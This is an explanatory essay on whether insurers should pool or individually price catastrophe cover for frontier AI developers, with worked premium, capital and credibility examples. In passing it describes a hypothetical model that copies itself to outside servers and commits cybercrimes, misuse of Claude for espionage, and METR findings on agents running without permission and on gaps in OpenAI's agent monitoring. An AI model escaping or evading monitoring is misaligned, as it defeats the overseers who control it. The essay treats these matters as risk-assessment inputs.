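# Risk pooling or individual pricing: how to insure frontier AI developers against catastrophic harm

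## What does it mean to pool risk, and what does it mean to price each developer's own?

In an insurance contract, one party pays a known sum and the other agrees to cover a loss that may or may not happen. For the companies that build the most capable AI systems, that loss is the compensation they would owe to other people if one of their systems caused a disaster. Insurers can pool this risk by spreading the losses over the whole industry, or price it individually by charging each company for the danger it creates. A scheme can do both at once, though people often speak of them as alternatives.

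### Who would buy the cover, and against what

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, but larger technology groups such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also train such models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI, defines frontier models as those no more than about a year behind the best. An insurer therefore has very few possible customers. A car insurer can average its mistakes over millions of drivers, while an insurer of frontier developers might have half a dozen clients.

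The harms at issue are rare events that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, roughly the level at which insurers begin to call an event a catastrophe. Large cyberattacks are the most immediate of these. In November 2025 Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed operators using its Claude model to automate espionage against dozens of targets, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own. Another is biological misuse, in which someone uses a model's help to make or spread a pathogen. For scale, Trout and colleagues estimate the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion.

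Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives an example of infrastructure failure in which an AI coding agent introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. In Trout's example of loss of control, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

Not all catastrophic harm from AI is insurable. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope, though under strain, with catastrophes that cause losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. They put losses above about $50 billion in a separate class, for which governments would have to provide most of the money. Nobody can insure against human extinction, which some experts consider a possible result of losing control of AI.

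Much of the writing in favor of insuring these developers comes from people at a company with a commercial interest in it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers would need to price AI risks. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that it launched with $15 million of seed funding from investors including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Cristian Trout, lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and sole author of *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, works at AIUC. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer that the developers would own. Kvist and Dattani are co-founders of AIUC.

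AIUC did not fund the 2025 article. According to a disclosure attached to Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, AIUC did not fund that essay either, and the research behind it predates Trout's move to the company. The contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also include staff of QBE and Generali, insurers likely to sell the cover, and of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are likely to buy it. These ties are a reason for extra care with any claim that insurers can measure AI risk well, since that ability is AIUC's product, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

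### From expected loss to premium

Suppose each of five imaginary developers, A to E, has some yearly chance of causing a $2 billion loss that its insurance would have to pay. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real company.

| Developer | Yearly chance of a $2 billion loss | Expected yearly loss | Uniform premium before costs | Premium minus expected loss |
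|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | $4 million | $20 million | +$16 million |
| B | 0.5% | $10 million | $20 million | +$10 million |
| C | 1.0% | $20 million | $20 million | 0 |
| D | 1.5% | $30 million | $20 million | −$10 million |
| E | 1.8% | $36 million | $20 million | −$16 million |
| All five | | $100 million | $100 million | 0 |

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its chance of happening. For C, that is 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million a year. This is a long-run average, since C will lose nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion in the other one. Expected loss is the starting point for the premium, which is the price of the cover.

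An individual premium is based on each developer's own expected loss, so A pays $4 million a year and E pays $36 million. A uniform premium divides the $100 million total equally among the five developers, so each pays $20 million. The insurer collects the same amount either way, but under the uniform premium A and B together pay $26 million a year more than they would under individual pricing, which lowers the premiums for D and E.

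Real premiums are higher than this because they also cover running costs and risk capital, the money an insurer holds beyond expected claims so that it can pay in a very bad year. If the five developers' accidents are independent, there is about a 5 percent chance of at least one in a given year. The insurer would wait around twenty years for a claim, on average, and then owe everything it had collected. If the claim came in the first year, the insurer would have collected $100 million and would owe $2 billion.

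Regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to survive such losses. Trout and colleagues describe the typical standard, used in the European Union's Solvency II rules among others, as enough to cover a loss expected only once in 200 years. An insurer of all five developers would need $2 billion, enough for one such loss, because two in the same year would happen only about once in 1,100 years, again if they are independent. If the owners of that capital want a return of 5 percent a year, another invented figure, the $2 billion costs $100 million a year, as much as the total expected losses. For rare and very large risks, then, the cost of holding capital can add as much to the price of insurance as the expected losses do.

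An insurer can pass on part of its risk by buying insurance of its own, called reinsurance. The insurer might pay the first $200 million of any claim itself and give a reinsurer part of the premium in exchange for a promise to pay the rest.

Two terms in the contract determine how much of a loss the insurer covers. The retention is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays. The policy limit is the most that the insurer will pay. Suppose C had bought a smaller policy, with a retention of $100 million and a limit of $1 billion, and then caused its $2 billion loss. C would pay the first $100 million, the insurer would pay the next $1 billion, and C would pay the remaining $900 million. Limits can also apply to each claim separately. In an example from Trout, a technology company with a $5 million per-claim limit suffers a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, and its insurer owes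 $5 million in total.

This section concerns liability cover, which pays people whom the policyholder has harmed and usually pays the policyholder's legal costs as well. First-party insurance pays for damage to the policyholder's own property or business. Liability cover applies to accidents, and a developer cannot insure its own deliberate wrongdoing. If outsiders use a model to commit crimes, a court might hold the developer liable for weak safeguards, but Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse.

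### Why the price matters for safety

Adverse selection is the tendency of safer parties to leave insurance priced for the average risk. Developer A has a reason to leave because its premium is $20 million and its expected loss is $4 million. If it leaves, the average risk of those who stay rises.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A developer with full cover at a fixed price gains little from expensive safety testing, because the insurer keeps most of the savings from any harm avoided.

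A developer is judgment-proof when it would owe more in damages than its assets are worth, because the amount it can't pay does not deter it. If B owned only $500 million, it could lose no more than that, so its own expected loss would be $2.5 million a year, while the expected harm to others would still be $10 million a year.

This last problem affects some developers more than others. Trout thinks damages of around $20 billion are unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, each of which has net assets in the hundreds of billions, and expects the problem to be more serious for smaller frontier companies. Without putting more of those smaller companies' assets at risk, an individual premium turns a distant disaster they could never fully pay for into a yearly bill that shrinks if they become safer. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy such cover, since it would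 be paying to insure damages it would otherwise escape. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that compulsion eliminates adverse selection.

Individual prices also weaken moral hazard and adverse selection, provided the insurer can tell A from E. The two main ways to try are experience rating, which adjusts a premium based on the policyholder's past claims, as car insurers do, and evaluation-based rating, which relies on tests, audits and inspections.

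In the wider market for AI cover, insurers have barely begun to price each client's own risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes insurers that cannot see which models their clients run, how the clients govern them, or whether their claimed safeguards exist, and so cannot price moral hazard or adverse selection. Those clients are mostly businesses that use AI. Frontier developers are few enough that an insurer could study each one closely, although that does not guarantee a reliable estimate of its risk.

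### Three things that people call pooling

Pooling risk can mean that the members of a group share their losses. Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia Contributionship of 1752 was a fire insurer owned by the householders it covered, so when one member's house burned, the common fund paid. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that it also encouraged building in brick and spread fire-prevention practices. The company could share the cost of fires among its members and still treat wooden houses differently from brick ones.

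Members of a pool can pay into a fund beforehand or divide the cost of a loss after it happens (retrospective assessment). They can also pool risk without an insurer. A proposal published in Lawfare, from outside AIUC, would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible company can pay.

Members who agree to share a loss must still decide how to divide it. *Axiomatic characterizations of some simple risk-sharing rules* (2024) gives exact definitions of two rules that are widely used in practice. S denotes the group's total loss, n the number of members and mᵢ the expected loss of member i.

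- Under the uniform rule, every member pays S ÷ n.
- Under the mean-proportional rule, member i pays S × mᵢ ÷ (m₁ + … + mₙ), which is its share of the group's expected losses.

Suppose that A causes the year's only accident, although it is the least likely of the five developers to do so. Under the uniform rule, each developer pays $400 million. Under the mean-proportional rule, A pays $80 million, B $200 million, C $400 million, D $600 million and E $720 million. E pays nine times as much as A for an accident that A caused because, over the long run, E causes nine accidents for every one of A's, and A helps to pay for all of them.

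Under both rules, the group shares the whole loss, but only the proportional rule is actuarially fair. *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026) uses that term to mean that joining the pool doesn't change any member's expected payments. If all members have claims equally often, equal shares are fair only when their claims are also the same size on average. The five developers instead have claims of the same size, $2 billion, so equal shares would be fair only if their chances of an accident were also equal.

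Sharing a fund saves capital whether or not A and E pay the same. Five developers that each set aside $2 billion against their own accident would tie up $10 billion. One common fund of $2 billion would protect them nearly as well, as long as a single cause does not lead to accidents at several of them at once. That is a serious concern with AI systems, which may share weaknesses.

Pooling can also mean that insurers combine to cover a risk. Few insurers would want to face a $2 billion claim alone, but ten might each put up a tenth of the money. American insurers cover nuclear plants jointly, and British insurers set up Pool Re, with government support, to keep terrorism cover on sale after an IRA bombing in 1992. Such arrangements make more capital available for a risk, but they do not determine what each policyholder pays, and the policyholders need not have any obligations to one another.

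Pooling can also mean that everyone pays the same price. In health insurance, community rating charges the healthy and the sick the same premium for the same plan, because lawmakers want the healthy to support the sick. People can want AI developers to share losses without wanting safer developers to support riskier ones, so charging every developer the same price needs its own justification.

The table below sorts real arrangements by the two decisions. "Shared" means that several policyholders, or several insurers, have agreed to pay jointly for a loss that falls on one of them.

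| | Uniform price | Individual price |
|---|---|---|
| **Losses shared** | Second layer of US nuclear liability cover: after a very large accident, every reactor owes up to the same amount | American Nuclear Insurers: a group of insurers carries the loss together and adjusts each plant's premium for its engineering |
| **Losses not shared** | None | Self-insurance: Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own balance sheet |

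CSIS cites the Anthropic settlement as a sign that frontier developers cannot fully insure the lawsuits they already face. A pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company, belongs in the same category. It issues policies and collects premiums, but the parent still pays for its own losses, and no outsider has a stake in how careful the parent is.

The empty cell has no example because charging developers with unequal risks the same price always involves sharing losses. If A and E pay the same price into a scheme that covers them both, A pays for some of E's losses. Developers can also share losses while paying different prices. The American nuclear industry fits both cells in the upper row because it pays individual premiums for the first layer of cover and equal assessments for the layer above it. A scheme for AI developers could also use a different rule for each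 layer.

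## How much cover exists today, and would pooling create more?

Frontier developers can insure against ordinary lawsuits, but the cover they can buy is far less than the $2 billion policies in the five-developer example. Some of their current cover comes from policies that don't mention AI, and insurers are now securing the right to remove it.

### What a developer can buy

Trout describes three kinds of policy that may already cover a developer. Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) may pay when a negligently built AI agent gives wrong information or writes faulty code. General liability insurance may pay when an agent inside a physical product injures someone. A few cyber policies may pay when an agent opens a security hole. Very few of these policies explicitly cover AI. Insurers call cover "silent" when the wording neither includes nor excludes AI losses. Courts tend to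 side with the policyholder when a contract is ambiguous, so an insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced.

Trout and colleagues believe that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, and that insurers underestimate it. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the gap between their results only suggests that insurers underestimate the risk.

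Silent cover is of little use in a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Per-claim limits are also usually far below a policy's total limit. Both the exclusions and the per-claim limits could apply if a coding agent brought down a core technology platform.

Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI more broadly. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and according to a press report that CSIS cites, state insurance commissioners have approved over 80 percent of such requests. Insurers with approval can still choose not to exclude AI. Insurance Insider's June 2026 analysis, *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?*, describes insurers as reluctant to use exclusions while the market is softening, that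 is, while they are competing for clients with lower prices and looser terms. Silent cover may therefore persist despite the approvals, at least until a large claim.

Some specialist insurers do cover AI explicitly. CFC added AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. According to CSIS, such products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, or 15 percent of the $2 billion in the example.

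Insurers have enough money to offer more cover. Trout puts the largest single liability policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, in the low billions of dollars, and thinks some companies combine several policies to get as much as $20 billion of cover. The combined assets of American property and casualty insurers exceed what they owe by about $1.1 trillion. A $2 billion loss would use less than 0.2 percent of that surplus.

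Developers pay for any losses their insurers don't cover. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already insure some of their own risks through pure captives, and expects major AI companies to insure against AI catastrophes the same way. Smaller developers would have to pay very high prices for cover or go without it.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed *Form S-1* (2026), a preliminary prospectus for its first public sale of shares, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. American companies must use this document to tell investors about the risks they face. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quoted Anthropic's statement that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for potential liabilities from AI incidents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing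 Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic also said that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm.

Anthropic has also taken on risk from its customers. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that the company disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse others for certain losses without limit.

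Companies have a legal motive to list every danger they can think of, since shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about. The warning is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it matches what insurers have said privately about price and supply. It also describes two separate shortages, one of capacity and one of knowledge about how likely a disaster is. Pooling the money of several insurers or developers could add capacity, but it would not by itself improve estimates of that likelihood.

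### Why the price is so high

Trout asked insurers what they would do if a law required frontier developers to carry catastrophe cover. A few large insurers might sell policies with limits of a few hundred million dollars, charging about 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects insurers to be unwilling to sell policies with limits much above $500 million.

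The table compares those quotes with Trout's figures for two established kinds of insurance. The last column shows how often an insurer could pay out the full limit if it spent the whole premium on claims.

| Type of cover | Yearly price as a share of the limit | Price of a $2 billion limit at that rate | Full payouts the premium could fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05–0.5% | $1–10 million | One in 200 to 2,000 years |
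| Tech E&O | 0.3–3% | $6–60 million | One in 33 to 333 years |
| Frontier AI catastrophe | 6–10% | $120–200 million | One in 10 to 17 years |

No insurer has quoted a price for $2 billion of frontier AI cover, so the bottom row applies a rate for much smaller policies. The comparison is also rough because most cyber claims use only part of the limit, and the rate for very large and complex cyber risks is occasionally ten times higher. Still, the average developer in the example has an expected loss of $20 million a year, and at the quoted rates it would pay six to ten times that in premiums.

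The cost of capital could account for the whole difference. An insurer that covered only developer C would still need $2 billion in capital, which costs $100 million a year if its owners want a 5 percent return. Adding C's expected loss brings the premium to $120 million, or 6 percent of the limit. If the owners want 9 percent, the premium is $200 million, or 10 percent of the limit.

A large insurer would not need to charge C for all of that capital, because the same money could also back its hurricane and car policies. For such an insurer, ambiguity probably explains more of the price. A real insurer's advisers might put C's chance of an accident anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent, which would make the expected loss $10 million to $100 million. The insurer has reason to price toward the high end of that range, because underestimating the risk could lose it $2 billion and overestimating it would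 only lose it a client. Trout finds that insurers usually set high initial prices for novel risks, partly because they are unsure of the risk and partly because the contract may be unclear about what it covers.

Waiting for more data may not help much. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so claims from one year may be a poor guide to the next. In a 2025 assessment cited by CSIS, the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, applied a standard test of insurability to generative AI. It failed outright on three of the nine criteria: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses and the information available to insurers.

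It is unclear from the quotes how much of the price pays for capital, how much is a margin for ambiguity, and how much reflects a belief that the chance of a disaster is above 1 percent a year. Pooling can reduce the cost of capital, but it can't change insurers' views if they think the systems are dangerous.

High prices also discourage buyers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. A company with that much money could pay a $2 billion claim itself, so it has little financial reason to spend $120 million a year to insure an expected loss of $20 million. The gap in cover at this level may therefore come from weak demand as well as weak supply.

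### What pooling saves when accidents are independent

Suppose each of the five developers has C's 1 percent chance of a $2 billion accident, and one developer's accident makes another's no more likely. If each developer had its own insurer with no other clients, the five insurers would need $10 billion of capital in total, and each developer would pay about $120 million a year.

A single insurer covering all five would need only $2 billion in capital to meet the usual 1-in-200-year standard. That capital would cost $100 million and expected losses would add another $100 million, so the average premium would be $40 million, a third of what it was before.

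Pooling cuts the price by two-thirds in this example, although Trout says it is not very effective for rare and severe risks. The saving depends entirely on the accidents being independent. The developers would not need to own the insurer to get it, since an ordinary insurer covering all five would save the same capital.

The pool's losses would still vary widely from year to year. The standard deviation, which measures how far losses typically are from their average, is about $199 million a year for one developer, ten times its expected loss. For the average loss across five developers whose losses are independent, it is $89 million, more than four times the expected loss.

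### What happens when accidents are linked

Developers' losses could be linked for several reasons. If developers train their models in similar ways, the models may share a weakness. An attacker who finds a way around one company's safeguards may be able to reuse it against another's. Trout and colleagues want insurers to study supply chains that depend on a few companies, and failures that emerge when many AI agents interact, which could involve several developers' agents at once.

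The law can link losses even when the accidents are separate. Once a court finds one developer liable for a certain kind of harm, people with similar complaints can sue the others. Copyright claims already follow this pattern. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and CSIS notes that the New York Times and a group of authors are suing OpenAI.

A single accident would also be much more expensive for an insurer that covers both the developer and its customers. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a defect in one model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses as well as from the developer. This overlap would not make accidents at different developers coincide. For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at model suppliers.

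Correlation, written r, measures how closely two members' losses move together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for losses that always coincide. If n members have equally variable losses, and every pair has the same correlation, the standard deviation of their average loss, compared with that of one member alone, is

√[(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n].

The 1 in the formula comes from variation in each member's own losses, and (n − 1)r comes from the correlation between its losses and those of the other members. The next table applies the formula to five members. The third column gives the number of fully independent members that would spread risk as well as these five. The last column gives the chance that a second developer has an accident in the same year as the first, if each has a 1 percent chance overall.

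| Correlation | Standard deviation, compared with one member alone | Equivalent number of independent members | Chance of an accident at a second developer, given one at the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 2.3 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.7 | About 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Adding members helps only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.3, the ratio never falls below 0.55, however many members join. Nobody has measured the correlation between catastrophic accidents at different developers. A figure of 0.3 seems high for separate technical failures, since each accident would raise the chance of another at a given rival from 1 percent to 31 percent (last column). It is more plausible for lawsuits over a practice that all the developers share.

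The standard deviation can make a pool look safer than it is. Suppose one shared cause accounts for just over half of each developer's risk, so that all five have accidents together slightly more than once in 200 years. The correlation is then about 0.5, and judging by the ratio of 0.77, pooling still helps a little. But to meet the 1-in-200-year standard, the pool would have to hold $10 billion, as much as five separate insurers combined, and the premium would return to $120 million. If the shared cause accounted for only 30 percent of the risk, the pool could meet the standard with $2 billion, but about once in 333 years it would owe $10 billion and be unable to pay most of it.

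### When a small pool makes things worse

Sharing losses can hurt insurers even when accidents are independent, if a single loss is large enough. Suppose five insurers each have $1 billion of capital, and each covers a different developer against a $10 billion loss that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Without sharing, each insurer has a 1 percent chance of going bankrupt each year. If the five split every claim equally, a single accident costs each of them $2 billion and bankrupts them all, and the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 4.9 percent.

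If 25 such insurers, each with its own separate risk of the same size, split every claim, one accident in a year would cost each of them $400 million and two would cost $800 million. They could survive either loss. They would go bankrupt only if three or more accidents happened in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.2 percent. Compared with carrying its risk alone, an insurer is nearly five times as likely to go bankrupt if it shares with four others, but only about a fifth as likely if it shares with 24.

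*Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) models a market in which insurers may refuse to sell catastrophe cover or to share losses through reinsurance, even though together they have enough capital to absorb the losses. Each insurer would gain from sharing only if enough others joined. This trap can arise when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are not much rarer than large ones, and when an insurer can lose no more than its capital. The paper suggests that a central agency could get insurers to join together.

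Pooling helps less when losses have a heavier tail. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to 1 ÷ x^α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. If five members have independent losses, the chance that their average loss exceeds some very high level is about 5^(1 − α) times the chance for one member. Pooling therefore makes such a loss one-fifth as likely when α is 2, makes no difference when α is 1, and makes the loss more than twice as likely when α is 0.5. There have been far too few AI disasters to estimate α. A policy limit caps what the insurer pays, but someone still has to bear the losses above the limit.

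In the example with five insurers, victims would collect $1 billion from one insurer acting alone and $5 billion from all five together. A government might therefore want insurers to share these losses even when each would rather not.

Five developers can't provide 25 separate AI risks, so a pool limited to AI would probably fall short of this threshold for the largest losses. Insurers that also cover storms, earthquakes and shipwrecks can spread the losses from an AI catastrophe across their other business. A pool of insurers could therefore cover losses too large for a pool of developers.

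### Why a mutual might still suit the developers

Developers whose losses move together can still benefit from a different kind of contract. Neil Doherty and Georges Dionne argued in *Insurance with Undiversifiable Risk* (1993) that a conventional fixed-premium policy handles shared risk poorly. A better contract separates the part of a loss that is particular to one member from the part that affects the whole group. The insurer covers the first part, and the members share the second by receiving dividends in good years and bearing the cost in bad ones. A mutual can do this easily because its policyholders own it, but an investor-owned insurer can also offer policies that pay dividends.

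Under such a contract, developers don't have to pay outside investors to bear their shared risk. They also pay less for uncertainty about the odds of an accident. If five developers disagree about whether the yearly chance of an accident is 1 percent or 5 percent, they can still agree to pay a cautious premium, since the mutual will return the surplus if the lower figure turns out to be right. An investor-owned insurer with a fixed premium would keep the surplus. Partly for this reason, Trout expects a mutual of AI developers to charge substantially less than ordinary insurers forced to cover them.

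The mutual could not remove the shared part of the risk. If all five developers had $2 billion accidents in the same year, they would owe an average of $2 billion each, the same as without insurance.

### Would the members be able to pay?

One $2 billion claim would use up 20 years of the example pool's $100 million yearly payments. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in that time is about 63 percent. By the end of the third year, the pool would have $300 million, ignoring interest, so a claim then would require another $340 million from each member. If the pool kept no fund and relied entirely on retrospective assessment, each member would owe $400 million after a claim.

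Anthropic could easily afford that today, since $400 million is about 0.3 percent of the $131 billion it has on hand. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times that sum. Those purchases will presumably stretch over years. Anthropic will need future revenue or new investment to pay for them, and an AI disaster could threaten both.

Smaller developers might struggle sooner. In mid-2025 Trout estimated yearly revenue at about $100 million for Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and about $30 million for the French company Mistral. Both may have grown a great deal since, but an equal assessment of $400 million could still be too much for companies like these. The pool could instead set assessments by size, with the largest members paying more.

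The bill would also come at a bad time. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI was a risk to its business, even if its own models had not caused the harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Customers might leave, and governments might restrict the whole industry. Trout thinks OpenAI's investors might not put in more money after a sudden $20 billion liability, and might instead try to sell their shares and drive the company toward bankruptcy.

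If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would owe $500 million each. If a second developer could not pay, the remaining three would owe about $667 million each. Each failure would increase the amount owed by companies that the same disaster had already weakened.

The pool could avoid this by making each member deposit $400 million in advance, in safe assets that don't depend on the AI industry. That would guarantee payment of one $2 billion claim, but the money would no longer be available for computing power or research. If a developer could have earned 5 percentage points more a year by investing the money elsewhere, the deposit would cost it $20 million a year, the same as its share of the cost of outside capital in the earlier example. Promises to pay later look cheaper mainly because the members, and the people they might harm, carry the risk that a member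 will default.

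## Can an insurer tell one developer's risk from another's?

To charge individual premiums, an insurer must know at least roughly that developer A has a 0.2 percent yearly chance of a $2 billion accident and developer E a 1.8 percent chance. Insurers usually start with a client's past claims. Flo and Rudolf, two founders who spent a month exploring an AI insurance business and talked to 15 people in the industry, found that insurers consider claims histories the "gold standard" of evidence. Frontier developers have no claims history for catastrophic accidents. Flo and Rudolf decided against selling to them, partly because the developers understand their own risk much better than an insurer would.

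### What a clean record is worth

Actuaries use credibility theory to decide how far a client's own record should move its premium. A client with worse losses than average will probably do somewhat worse than average in future, and credibility, as *An Introduction to Basic Credibility* puts it, quantifies how much worse. Before running costs and capital,

premium = Z × own average loss + (1 − Z) × group average loss.

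Z is the weight on the client's own record, from 0 to 1. In the version that the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published in 1967, Z = n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of years of data. *A Graphical Illustration of Experience Rating Credibilities*, a Casualty Actuarial Society paper, defines k as the variance of a single client's losses from year to year, averaged over all clients, divided by the variance between the clients' true expected losses. When losses vary far more because of luck than because of real differences between clients, k is large and a client's record deserves little weight.

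In the five-developer example, a developer with a yearly accident chance of p has a year-to-year variance of p(1 − p), counting one $2 billion accident as 1. This variance averages about 0.00986 across the five. Their true chances differ from the 1 percent average by at most 0.8 percentage points, and the variance between developers is 0.0000356. Dividing 0.00986 by 0.0000356 gives a k of about 277 years.

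| Years of data | Weight on own record (Z) | Yearly premium after no accidents | Yearly premium after one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | $19.9 million | $27.1 million |
| 5 | 1.8% | $19.6 million | $26.7 million |
| 20 | 6.7% | $18.7 million | $25.4 million |
| 100 | 26.5% | $14.7 million | $20.0 million |

Five years without an accident would save a developer about $350,000 a year. Even with that discount, Developer A would pay nearly five times its expected loss of $4 million. Developer E would probably get the discount too, because it has a 91 percent chance of going five years without an accident, compared with 99 percent for A. There is a 78 percent chance that none of the five developers has an accident in that time, in which case they would all still pay the same price.

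Even these weights are too high, because the formula assumes that each developer's risk stays the same while the insurer collects data. If AI changes so fast that only the last two years of data are relevant, Z can never exceed 0.7 percent. Claims alone therefore cannot support individual prices for frontier developers, and an insurer that relied on them would in effect charge a uniform premium.

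Experience rating works better when losses are frequent. Suppose that for every $2 billion accident, a developer has 100 smaller incidents, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment without doing much damage. A would then have one smaller incident every five years, and E almost two a year. If the number of incidents varies randomly around those averages, k falls to 2.8 years, and five years of incident records would get 64 percent of the weight.

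That calculation works only if small incidents predict disasters in the same ratio at every developer, which nobody has shown. A developer that reports many incidents may just be better at noticing them. The ratio may also change over time. Trout and colleagues describe an index, built by AIUC, in which AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent from 2023 to 2025, while the worst losses from a single incident appeared to grow. They warn that the data are noisy and cover a short period. If the trends are real, an insurer that based its price for catastrophe cover on the rate of small incidents would have lowered that price while the worst losses were growing.

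### Using tests in place of claims

The alternative is evaluation-based rating. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes treating test results as a substitute for the missing claims data, and gives a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is its chance per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next two factors adjust the price for the system's design and safeguards and for the industry that uses it. The accumulation factor adds a charge because one cause could produce claims from many clients at once.

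Red teaming, in which specialists try to make a system do harm, helps an insurer judge how bad an incident could be. Performance evaluations, which run the system on realistic tasks and count its failures, give a rough estimate of how likely an incident is. Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat such tests often, and note that some standards already require them every quarter. They also want insurers to find out who manages AI risk at the company, what powers those people have, and what the company's records of tests, incidents and near misses contain.

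Most of this is designed for businesses that use AI, where failures are common enough to count. The risk of a catastrophe is harder to measure. If testers run an agent on 30,000 tasks and it never fails, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 similar tasks. But a disaster would probably come from an unusual combination of circumstances that the testers had not thought to include. Flo and Rudolf's way around missing data for legal software was to show that an AI makes mistakes no more often than human lawyers, and then use the lawyers' claims history. But there is no comparable human record for an AI system that copies itself to outside servers.

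An insurer could instead model the steps that would lead to a loss and test each one. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It used models and information that developers shared to assess whether AI agents inside those companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and judged that the agents plausibly had all three. To set a premium, an underwriter would have to turn "plausibly" into a yearly probability and estimate the damage in dollars.

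### Three weeks inside OpenAI

Estimating those steps well requires access that developers rarely give to outsiders. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes one example of such access. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, two researchers, one each from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents for harmful behavior. They could read OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and the instructions given to the monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They gave OpenAI's staff a 61-page report.

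The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), they also estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI has since said it fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

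An underwriter might use that estimate to calculate a developer's expected loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's agents attempt something seriously harmful 20 times a year, monitoring stops 90 percent of the attempts in the traffic it covers, and one in 500 of the attempts that are not stopped causes a $2 billion loss. If monitoring covers 94 percent of traffic, the yearly chance of a loss is about 0.6 percent and the expected loss is $12 million. If it covers 75 percent, the chance is 1.3 percent and the expected loss is $26 million.

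The test measured only one of the four numbers in this calculation. If one attempt in 5,000 caused a disaster instead of one in 500, both expected losses would be a tenth as large. The developer with weaker coverage would still owe about twice as much as the other if the other three numbers were the same for both. Evaluations may therefore be more useful for setting developers' premiums relative to each other than for setting the overall level of premiums.

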